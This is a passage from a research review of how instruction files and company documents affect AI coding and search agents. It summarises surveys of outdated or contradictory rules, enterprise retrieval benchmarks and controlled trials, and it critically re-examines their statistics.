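Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 dependency rules, which state what one part of a program may import (take code from). A language model picked out the rules and translated them into a form that an automated checker could test, and a person reviewed each translation. The checker flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, and human review confirmed 33, or 18% of the 184. The true share is probably higher, because the checker had missed a violation in 5 of a sample of 40 rules that had passed.

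The code already violated most of these rules when they were written. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Developers on one project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 such imports when they wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a Go library from its business code while importing it in 107 places, and the number had not changed by the end of the study.

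Ghimire and Damian interpret such rules as describing the architecture a team wants. The MUI rule is sound as an instruction for new code, but an agent will be wrong if it reads the rule as a description of the existing project. Unless the file explains that a migration is under way, the agent sees only a rule and dozens of examples that contradict it. Ghimire and Damian leave it to future experiments to test whether an agent follows the rule or the examples. They advise developers to mark which rules are goals and to list the current exceptions.

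Human reviewers confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a rule. Five were in the 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent, a rate of 0.29% compared with 0.16% for the other commits, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference.

### Contradictions and files nobody revised

Some faults in an instruction file can also be found without comparing it to the code. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues compiled six such faults from 14 online articles about bad practice and looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. They used a language model to search for four of the faults, and one researcher reviewed what it flagged. They checked for the other two by counting lines and commits.

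| Fault | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | Repeats style rules that automatic tools already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context Bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Not needed |
| Skill Leakage | Includes instructions for rare tasks, which then load in every session | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
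| Init Fossilization | Has only one commit | 24 | Not needed |
| Blind References | Points to a document without explaining its purpose | 16 | 14 |

The most common faults waste context but don't necessarily mislead the agent. Contradictory rules are more serious. For example, the file for a project called Inkline had one rule to put new components in packages/ui/components and another to create them in packages/components. Of the files with confirmed contradictions, 81% had 200 lines or more. This is consistent with the habit of adding without deleting, but longer files also have more room for contradictions.

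Init Fossilization is meant to describe a file that an agent generated with a setup command, usually /init, and nobody revised afterwards, but dos Santos and colleagues counted every file with only one commit, without checking whether an agent had generated it. All 24 projects kept committing code after adding the file, two of them more than 1,500 times, so the files were not left over from abandoned projects.

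Zarzycki's census measures something closer to the fault as defined. Text typical of a setup command's output appeared in 15.8% of projects' instructions, and developers had later edited 82.4% of those, about the same share as for the rest. Roughly 3% of all instruction sets were therefore generated and never edited. The real figure may be higher, because the method mainly detects files generated by Claude Code.

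### A project in which outdated specifications misled agents

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a single project, a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of code. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, directed Claude Code to write all of it over 70 days of part-time work. The agents relied on 54 context files with about 26,200 lines in total, including 34 that mostly held specifications of individual subsystems.

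At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the combat specification still referred to old fields for character statistics, although the project had moved to a system that computed them. The agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and only testing during the same session revealed the mistake.

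To catch such cases earlier, Vasilopoulos wrote a drift detector that runs at the start of each session. It checks recent commits against a list of each subsystem's source files. If a subsystem's source files have changed but its specification has not, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context. Vasilopoulos also reviewed all the documents every two weeks and had agents update specifications alongside the code. Upkeep took one to two hours a week in total.

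The detector can give a warning when the specification is still correct after a code change. It can also miss an outdated specification if someone has edited the wrong paragraph. Vasilopoulos does not report how often either error occurs. The case shows that an outdated specification can misdirect an agent, but a single project without a comparison group cannot show how often this happens. Controlled experiments, covered later, address that question.

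### What the checkers miss

The combat specification also shows the limits of checking references. The old system was apparently still in the code, since the agent could connect its calculations to that system. If so, a program that looks for missing names would have passed the specification, even though its advice was wrong.

The surveys can miss outdated instructions in the same way. DOCER accepts a name if it appears anywhere in the current source code, even if it now refers to something else. Ghimire and Damian test whether src/server/routes/ exists, but not whether it still contains the API handlers. They also found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, but could check only about half of them. They often couldn't check the others because the rules named parts of the program that did not correspond to particular folders. Team conventions are even harder to check. If a file tells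 agents to get two approvals for every change and the team now requires one, nothing in the source code shows that the file is out of date.

A company's shared documents are mostly of this kind. In the earlier travel policy example, a program cannot check a file tree to find out whether the limit is 180 or 140 euros. Someone who knows the current policy would have to read each document, and outsiders usually cannot open a company's wiki or file store. Gholinejad warns that his figures do not extend to GitHub as a whole, let alone to private projects, and policies and meeting notes are even further from what he studied. They may well be in worse condition, because an agent that quotes last year's hotel limit gets no error. An agent that follows a dead path usually does, which gives developers a reason to correct the file.

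## How company documents change an agent's answers: experiments and benchmarks

Few companies will publish their mail and meeting notes, so most experiments on how agents use company documents use a fictional company. The researchers decide what happened in it, have language models write the messages and files, and ask the agent questions whose answers they already know. A fixed set of such questions with a scoring rule is a benchmark.

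### One question, step by step

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Their benchmark, which Salesforce released as HERB, has 39,190 records, including 33,632 Slack messages, 3,562 proposed code changes and 321 meeting transcripts. It also has 815 questions whose answers are in the records and 699 whose answers are not.

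For one question, the agent must find the employee IDs of the author and all reviewers of a product's requirements document. In the records, a product manager drafts the document and shares it in Slack, where one colleague comments. She revises it and presents it at a meeting, where two more colleagues suggest changes. Meanwhile, another employee asks for feedback on a different document, a system design.

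To answer, an agent has to find the requirements document, the Slack thread and the meeting transcript, and ignore comments on the system design. It then has to look up the IDs in a staff list, because the transcript gives only names and some employees share a name. An agent that stops after reading the Slack thread will return only two of the four correct IDs.

Choubey and colleagues score such lists by F1, which combines precision P (the share of returned IDs that are right) and recall R (the share of right IDs that the agent returned):

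F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The agent that stopped early has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. For questions about content, such as which planned features the team never built, a language model rates the answer from 1 to 100.

The best agent, running on GPT-4o, averaged 33 out of 100 across the question types, compared with 21 for the best system that searched only once. Choubey and colleagues read 50 of the GPT-4o agent's runs and found that it tended to rely on the first result instead of searching again. In 21 of those runs it used only the general text search, although it also had tools for looking up employees, customers and code changes.

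### Failures of search and failures of reasoning

A wrong answer may mean that the agent never found the evidence or that it misread what it found. Choubey and colleagues separated these causes by making the search easier in stages and then removing it. These are the average scores, rounded:

| Model | Agent searches all records | Agent searches one product's records | Model receives all of one product's records | Model receives only the evidence |
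|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 42 | 77 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 35 | 59 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 43 | 39 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 18 | 70 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60 points higher when it no longer had to find the evidence, but still fell 14 points short of a perfect score. Most of the points it originally lost were therefore due to search.

The remaining errors were mostly reasoning errors. Of 50 questions on which Gemini scored zero despite having the evidence, it reasoned wrongly on 32, overlooked part of the evidence on 16 and gave no answer on 2. A common mistake was to assume that people discussing an earlier release had worked on it. To find the customer with the most active bugs, the models had to collect every report, remove the fixed bugs and put back any that had been reopened, but they counted only the reopened ones.

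*DRBench* (Abaskohi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a ServiceNow benchmark, tests agents on longer tasks. An agent uses company files and the web to write a report on a broad question, such as how a grocery chain should respond to a new regulation. The researchers hid relevant facts in emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides, and measured how many the agent included in its report.

An agent running on GPT-5 recovered 36.5% of the facts when it had to search the company's applications and 38.9% when it received the files directly. Navigating the applications was therefore a small part of the difficulty for GPT-5, which still had to pick out the relevant facts from files full of other material. Direct access helped the weaker DeepSeek-V3.1 more, raising its recall from 22.6% to 31.0%.

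The scoring is strict. One hidden fact was that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024, and a Llama model that reported the 85% without the date got no credit. Agents also left out more than 90% of the irrelevant facts planted as distractions, though a report that contains few of the hidden facts will probably contain few of the distractions too.

Newer models do better, but search still limits them. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional company and tested GPT-5.4 with several kinds of search. The model answered 68.8% of the questions correctly with one keyword search that returned ten documents, and 51.4% with one vector search. An agent that could explore the files with shell commands for up to ten minutes answered 60.6% correctly, though its answers included more of the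 required facts than those from either single search. Sun and colleagues suggest that vector search did worse because its encoders were trained on too few project codenames and internal acronyms.

In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 80 questions from EnterpriseRAG-Bench that each require several documents. GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly when it searched for the documents and 87% when it was given the right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67% and 80%, so giving it the right documents eliminated less than half of its errors. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the benchmark, whose reference answers Sun and colleagues describe as open to revision.

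On HERB's content questions, GPT-5.5 scored 62 when it searched for documents and 67 when it was given the right ones, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 45 and 73. These scores can't be compared with those in the 2025 table, because Jeong and colleagues used a smaller set of documents and a different model as judge.

Jeong and colleagues also showed that organising the documents can help as much as a better model. Their system builds a page for each person, project or incident that appears in more than one document, with links to every document that mentions it. With these pages, Sol answered 81% of the EnterpriseRAG-Bench questions correctly, about the same as when it received the right documents. But such a page can gather scattered private information or reveal documents that the user isn't allowed to open. They therefore recommend building separate pages for each permission level.

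In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) credit most of their system's gains to letting the model search repeatedly and open documents itself. The system correctly answered 92% of the questions in FinanceBench, a financial benchmark, within two percentage points of its score when given the correct evidence. In Sun and colleagues' much larger collection, the agent that searched repeatedly was correct less often than a model given the results of one keyword search. The benefit of repeated search evidently depends on the tools and the collection.

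### How length, order and irrelevant text affect answers

Giving a model more documents makes it more likely that the evidence is among them, but also gives the model more to read. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used a relevant passage best when it was at the beginning or end of a long context. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

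The HERB results show a similar effect on company records. Llama 3.1 405B scored 70 when given only the evidence and 18 when given all of the product's records, which contained the same evidence in roughly 16 times as much text. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 9 points when given the full records. Irrelevant text thus harmed some models available in 2025 much more than others.

The newest results come from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MMEnterprise-Bench*, who simulated 30 workplace projects with 7,140 records, including slides and charts. For each of 1,613 questions, one search selected 10, 50 or 100 records for the model to read. The first row below gives the share of the necessary evidence that the search found, and the others give the share of correct answers:

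| | 10 records | 50 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | 41.3% | 57.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.6% | 68.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.6% | 63.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.6% | 50.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 23.6% | 25.0% | 22.2% |

The stronger models gained more from the additional evidence than they lost to the additional clutter, while the smallest Qwen model gained almost nothing from the evidence. This is encouraging for anyone choosing how many records to retrieve, but it does not prove that length no longer matters, because the amount of evidence grew with the amount of text. Isolating the effect of length would require keeping the evidence fixed and adding only irrelevant records. Lee and colleagues also always listed the records by date, so they did not test whether the position effect that Liu and colleagues described persists in these models.

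More text can also make a model less likely to report that an answer is missing. Of 87 questions that the records could not answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 87.4% as unanswerable with 10 records and 74.7% with 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 65.5% to 72.4%, so the effect does not hold for every model.

Irrelevant documents also make search less effective, before the model reads anything. As Sun and colleagues enlarged their collection from 5,000 documents to more than 500,000, both keyword and vector search returned less of the evidence in their top ten results. A larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Current documents therefore become harder to find if a company never deletes old ones, even accurate ones.

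### When genuine documents disagree

Genuine documents can disagree for several reasons, and an agent's response should depend on the reason. If the 2026 travel policy replaced the 2023 version, the agent should give the new limit. If one document gives the limit for Paris and another the limit for Leipzig, both are right, and the agent should ask where the employee is going. If two managers disagree about whether to raise the limit, there is no single answer yet, and the agent should report both views.

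In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for conflicts among search results, with help from human annotators. Lee and colleagues list it as covering disagreements between sources and changes over time, but not workplace records. Their own benchmark covers both kinds of conflict in a simulated workplace, where colleagues correct a figure in one place while old copies remain elsewhere.

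In one example, a revised memo corrects an interview count from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with a value of 23. An entry in Notion still says 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, which is the corrected interview count.

Another example concerns a deadline that moved from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. The model correctly gave the current deadline, but when asked for the deadline before the change, it gave the new one again. A system that always used the newest record would give the same two answers. An employee asking why a colleague missed the original deadline would get the wrong explanation.

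With 10 records, Sol correctly answered 36.3% of the questions about conflicting sources and 32.5% of those about changes over time. With 50 records, both figures rose to about 55%. Lee and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models struggle to resolve conflicts. But some of the failures must be due to the search, since 10 records contained only 41% of the necessary evidence overall.

Sun and colleagues' results support this caution. With keyword search, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 90% of their questions about conflicting documents. But there were only 20 such questions, and according to Lee and colleagues, the benchmark counts only the current value as correct. An agent that always preferred the newest document could score well and still fail the deadline question. A later section covers outdated documents.

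### Facts the model knows and facts only the workspace holds

Asked who is president of Peru, a model has an answer from training and can notice when a document contradicts it. Asked for a company's hotel limit, it has no independent answer with which to check the document. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters for an ideal reader. Let B be the claim in document D and A the only alternative:

odds of B after reading D = odds of B before reading D × P(D | B) / P(D | A)

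Suppose a document states B, and such a statement is ten times as likely if B is true as if A is true. A reader who was 99.9% sure of A would now give B about a 1% chance, while a reader with no prior opinion would give it 91%. Language models may not update this way, but like the second reader, they have nothing from training to weigh against a document about a private fact.

HERB's facts are private. Without any documents, GPT-4o scored zero on questions about people, customers and files, even though it had generated the company's data. On content questions it still scored 18 out of 100, probably because a plausible general answer earns some credit. Other benchmarks mix private and public facts. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), for example, draws its workspace files partly from public web material and separately tests whether models can answer without the files. Without that test, researchers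 couldn't tell whether a correct answer came from the files or from the model's training.

An agent can still check a private fact by looking for a second document, comparing dates or asking whether the claim is plausible. The plausibility check would catch a hotel limit of 18,000 euros, but not one of 180 euros that the company never set. An experiment showing that models reject false claims about world leaders does not show that they would reject a false hotel limit.

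A model may also fill a gap in the documents with general knowledge. Abaskohi and colleagues report that their GPT-4o agent often relied on what it already knew, or on the web, when the company's own files held the facts it needed. For another question, the agents needed to look online for FSMA 204, a food safety regulation that none of the company's files mentioned. They searched for phrases such as "grocery store customer trust", and none retrieved the rule.

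Documents on a related subject can make it harder for a model to recognise that it lacks the answer. GPT-4o correctly identified 89% of HERB's unanswerable questions when it had no documents, but only 23% when it could search as an agent. Among the other models tested as agents, the figure ranged from 6% to 64%. GPT-5.4 later recognised all 20 unanswerable questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, but that set is small, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Lee and colleagues' questions suggest the problem persists.

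### What artificial companies can show about real ones

An artificial company lets researchers give a model exactly the right documents and see what changes. To produce the HERB table for a real company, they would first have to establish the true answer to every question. The comparison between conditions is therefore the most useful result, whereas the absolute scores depend heavily on how hard the designers made the task. *OrgForge* (2026), for example, sets the probabilities in its simulated company so that about 70% of the decisions made in video calls appear only in the transcripts. A different setting would have raised or lowered the same agents' scores.

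Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI software company Onyx, compared their artificial documents with some of Onyx's own. The average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in both collections, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages. By this measure, finding the right document should be about as hard in the artificial company as at Onyx. But documents on different subjects resembled each other more in the artificial company (0.50, against 0.36 at Onyx), and its chat threads stayed unrealistically on topic. One company is also a narrow basis for comparison, especially when it is the researchers' own.

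Some of what employees know never reaches a document. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) point out that hallway conversations leave few traces and that a reply such as "sounds good" can commit a team to a decision. They also criticise DRBench because its files never conflict. Their simulated projects run for months and involve up to 25 employees. Standard agents averaged below 80% on each of their four datasets. They designed the emails to keep events and causes consistent, but did not explicitly model the statistics or the unspoken meanings of real correspondence.

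A benchmark based on a real company may contain little of the company's writing. *EmailBench* (2026) takes its people and relationships from the published emails of the energy company Enron, but uses 65 new messages with synthetic text.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real work by turning records of actual workplace sessions into 852 tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored highest on a manually checked subset of 120 tasks, at 0.663 out of 1. Zhong and colleagues have published their method but not the data, because the sessions contain internal company material. Other researchers therefore cannot check the tasks or run newer models on them.

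## Whether instruction files help coding agents: controlled trials

Researchers can use open-source software to test agents on real work and still publish the tasks. They take a change that developers already made to a project, return the code to its earlier state, and ask an agent to make the change again. They keep the project's instruction file for some runs and remove it for others, so a consistent difference between the runs should come from the file. None of the trials below used deliberately wrong files, though the real ones probably contained a few outdated references.

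### Files from developers and files from agents

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared agents working with no instruction file, with a file the agent generated using its recommended setup command, and with a file written by the project's developers. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, in which an agent succeeds if its code passes the tests. None of those projects has a developer-written instruction file, so they could evaluate only generated files on these tasks. To test developer-written files, they built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that had them.

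The researchers selected these tasks from 5,694 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Many of the original descriptions were vague or empty, so a coding agent rewrote them and wrote new tests. The researchers reviewed the tests by hand and edited those for 25 tasks because they were too specific. For example, one test required a particular error message that the task had not asked for.

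Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once under each condition. These are the success rates on the 138 tasks:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

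On average, developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, while generated files lowered it by about 2 points. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered it by 0.5 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-value for developers' files was 0.21, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 21% of the time if the files had no effect. For generated files, the p-values were 0.37 and 0.87.

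This does not prove that developers' files have no effect. If the errors are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.21 puts the estimate about 1.25 standard errors from zero, which gives

standard error ≈ 2.4 / 1.25 ≈ 1.9 points

95% interval ≈ 2.4 ± 1.96 × 1.9, or about −1 to +6 points

The true effect could therefore be a small loss or a useful gain. Qwen, the weakest model, gained 7.9 points, and Sonnet, the strongest, lost 2.9. Weaker models may need more guidance, but each rate in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the pattern could easily be chance.

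Developers' files did better than generated ones by about 4 points on average (p = 0.038). This was the only statistically significant result among the four comparisons, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

The effect on cost was clearer, with statistically significant overall increases for both kinds of file. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. Gloaguen and colleagues describe 19% as the maximum for developers' files, but according to their own cost figures it is the average. The largest increase was for Codex with GPT-5.2, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, or 42%.

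### How the files changed the agents' work

The files thus had a clearer effect on how the agents worked than on whether they solved the task. Gloaguen and colleagues counted tool calls and found that agents with an instruction file ran more tests and searched and read more files. Files written by developers added an average of 3.3 steps per task and led GPT-5.2 to generate 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

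The agents generally followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of this gap may arise because files are more likely to mention uv in projects that use it. But on the same tasks, agents also used uv and project-specific tools more often with a file than without one. Failure to follow instructions therefore does not explain why success hardly changed.

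Many instruction files also describe how the code is organised. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had such an overview, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. To test whether overviews helped agents find the right place sooner, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first opened or edited a file that the original developers had changed. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce this number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

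Gloaguen and colleagues then removed one type of content at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, the average cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on their benchmark and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite, and success did not change significantly. They advise developers not to use generated files for now, and to limit their own files to requirements that the README does not already cover.

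### A warning about slow tests

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models and tested a different way of delivering the text. Its 17 tasks came from three Python projects. The agent had either no instruction file, the whole file in its context from the start, or a wiki in its workspace and a hint to consult it. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17, three times under each condition, for 288 scored runs.

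| Agent | No file | File always loaded | Wiki read on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the difference was one more success in 45 runs. Codex did slightly worse with the file and worse still with the wiki, but this difference was not significant either.

These results are weak evidence that instruction files make no difference. In Khatri's simulations, a trial of this size detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks also had the same result under every condition, so they could not reveal a difference. On four tasks that Codex solved only some of the time, it succeeded in 7 of 12 runs without the file and 5 of 12 with the file or the wiki.

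Khatri estimates that any effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but acknowledges that the trial was too small to establish these limits firmly. In two of the three projects, the comparison with the wiki is also confounded by length. The wiki had about 10 times as many words as the instruction file in one project and about 18 times as many in the other, so the content differed as well as the way the agent read it.

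The third project, a compiler called opshin, had the same text in the always-loaded file and the wiki. Its instruction file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run. It did so 2.44 times with the file always loaded and 1.67 times with the wiki. Average running time fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it always loaded and 2,032 with the wiki.

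The file may have saved time without improving the code, by leading the agent to run only the relevant tests instead of waiting for all of them. But Khatri noticed this pattern only after the trial, and the test counts cover just four tasks, one of which did not fit the pattern (p = 0.25). Khatri describes the effect as dose-dependent, although the file and the wiki gave the same warning. Codex's running time did not change.

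### Faster runs in one trial, higher costs in another

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens.

Output is only a small part of the tokens a model processes, and the median total token count rose by 1.3%, while the mean fell by 9.9%. Only the reductions in running time and output tokens were statistically significant.

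Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the agent's code worked. They inspected 50 outputs to confirm that the agent had really attempted the tasks, but an attempt can look reasonable and still fail. The Agentic AI Foundation warns in its guide to AGENTS.md against treating the time savings as evidence of better code.

Khatri thinks this trial contradicts that of Gloaguen and colleagues, and suggests that the choice of agent may explain why. Khatri says that Lulla and colleagues tested a Codex-family agent, while Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude-family agents. Khatri argues that a task that is borderline for one agent may be too easy or too hard for another to show any effect of instruction files. Khatri's data support the point about difficulty, since 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them.

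But the description of the agents is wrong, because Gloaguen and colleagues used Claude Code in only one of their four combinations. Two used Codex and the fourth used Qwen Code. Codex with GPT-5.2, the combination closest to the one Lulla and colleagues tested, had the largest increase in cost. The agent family therefore cannot explain why one trial found savings and the other found extra costs.

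In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani attributes the disagreement to who wrote the files. He argues that developers' files contain knowledge an agent could not easily discover, whereas generated files repeat what is already in the project. This fits the difference in success between the two kinds of file, but it doesn't explain why developers' files also made agents more expensive to run in Gloaguen and colleagues' trial.

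The trials contradict each other less than Khatri suggests, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure success. The trials' results still differ on how much work the agents did, perhaps partly because the tasks differed in size. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in five files, while those in the other trial changed 119 lines on average and up to 1,973. Lulla and colleagues also chose instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. They suggest that such descriptions save the agent from exploring, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for this benefit and did not find it. Testing these explanations would require running the same tasks with the same instruction files and measuring time, cost and success together.

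### How reliably agents follow a rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how often an agent follows its instruction file, using a rule that no agent would follow by chance. The file told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked the functions from 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects. Without an instruction file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. With one, Sonnet 4.6 included it in roughly 60% to 68% of functions on the main project, depending on the file's setup.

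The comparison shows that the file caused the behaviour, but also that the agent often ignored a rule that was easy to understand and took one line to follow. Compliance could be higher or lower for a rule that requires judgement.

McMillan varied four features of the files to see which affected compliance:

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
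| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five positions from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, and with two more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a statistically detectable effect. A Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradiction have no effect, favouring that conclusion over the alternative by factors of about 10 and 19. The trial could rule out only effects larger than about 6 points for position and number of files.

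The survey of faults covered earlier flagged files of 200 lines or more. McMillan found no sign that the agent followed the rule less often in files of up to 500 lines, though such files may have other problems. The contradictory rule was a general preference against comments inside functions, while the main rule said that an audit system required the marker. Two equally specific rules might interfere with each other more.

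Compliance differed much more between tasks. It ranged from 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. It also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session. If p is the probability of compliance, the odds are p / (1 − p), and on average they fell by 5.6% with each function:

odds for function n = odds for function 1 × 0.944ⁿ⁻¹

For example, if the probability is 80% for the first function, the odds are 4. By the eleventh function, the odds fall to 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

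The formula describes an average, and results differed widely between tasks. The odds fell by 17% per function while the agent built an analytics page, but there was no detectable steady decline while it added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came early, at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data and recommends a further trial to confirm it.

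With the same file and project, the more capable Opus 4.6 included the comment in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6. For important rules, McMillan recommends automated checks of the finished code and hooks that repeat the rule during the session.

### Whether it matters what the rules say

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that an instruction file helps mainly by being present. The researchers collected 679 instruction files from GitHub and tested several sets of rules on Claude Code with Opus 4.6. They chose 58 tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three attempts without rules. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks.

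In the main comparison, the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules and 63.8% with rules the researchers wrote to reflect good practice. It also solved 63.8% with three instruction files picked at random. With the other five sets, which included rules for the wrong kind of programming and popular rules with their sentences shuffled, it solved between 56.9% and 60.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost any relevant-looking instructions prompt the model to work more carefully.

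The gain from the researchers' own rules came from 14 tasks that the agent solved only with them, minus 6 that it solved only without them:

(14 − 6) / 58 ≈ 13.8 points

If each of these 20 tasks were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time. None of the seven sets did significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on all seven scoring higher, which would have a probability of (½)⁷, or about 0.8%, if the comparisons were independent.

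But all seven comparisons used the same set of runs without rules, so they were not independent. If the agent was unlucky in those runs, all seven sets would look helpful. A second experiment on the same tasks gives some reason to suspect this. Its average success rate without rules was 60.3%, and only two of the seven sets had scored higher than that in the first experiment. It also found no significant difference between files with 0 and 50 rules.

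Zhang and colleagues also tested which individual rules helped or harmed, by removing one at a time from a set of 18 and using 35 tasks. Success fell by more than 5 points when they removed any of three rules, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised success by more than 5 points, and these all told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style. They conclude that developers should tell agents what not to do rather than what to do.

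The evidence for this advice is weak. The pattern disappears if the threshold is 10 points instead of 5, and a test without a threshold gives p ≈ 0.13. The rule against installing new software packages was one of the three helpful prohibitions, but when the agent had only that rule, it failed 4 of 17 tasks it normally solved, which tied for the worst result of any single rule. Small patches also tend to do well on SWE-bench tasks, so a ban on unrelated changes may help more there than in other work.

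The trial provides little evidence about project-specific instructions. Zhang and colleagues classified 64.9% of the collected rules as project-specific and designed their experiments around the others, which could apply to many projects. Evidence that general rules are interchangeable would not show that project-specific instructions, such as build commands, are too.

### When a change in process affects the outcome

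Jarmak (2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and other records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and finds that improving one part of an agent system often fails to improve the final result. One reason this can happen with an instruction file is that the file can turn a failure into a success only if it supplies something the agent lacked.

Khatri examined failures in which the agent's code passed all but a few tests. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but its code renewed the token only after a request failed. In another, the agent knew which arguments the program should reject but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked programming skill rather than facts about the project. When Khatri reran these two tasks under all three conditions, the instruction file never turned a consistent failure into a success. The conclusion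 rests on one person's reading of a handful of failures, so it cannot show how often missing knowledge is the cause.

Gloaguen and colleagues found signs that instruction files help more when a project has no other documentation. They removed the other documentation from the projects and repeated the trial with every agent except Claude Code. Generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than developers' files. Many less popular projects have little documentation, which may be why some developers report that instruction files help.

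These trials also measure success by whether the code passes tests, which do not check everything a team wants. In McMillan's trial, sessions in which the agent followed the rule more often were not detectably more likely to pass, after accounting for the task. This is unsurprising, because a comment does not change what a program does. Following a more important rule can also make no difference to test results. In the earlier example of a team removing the MUI library, an agent could build a new page with MUI and pass every test, even though it had added to the code the team was trying to replace. The page would count as a success with or without the instruction file, so pass rates cannot show whether the rule was worth writing.

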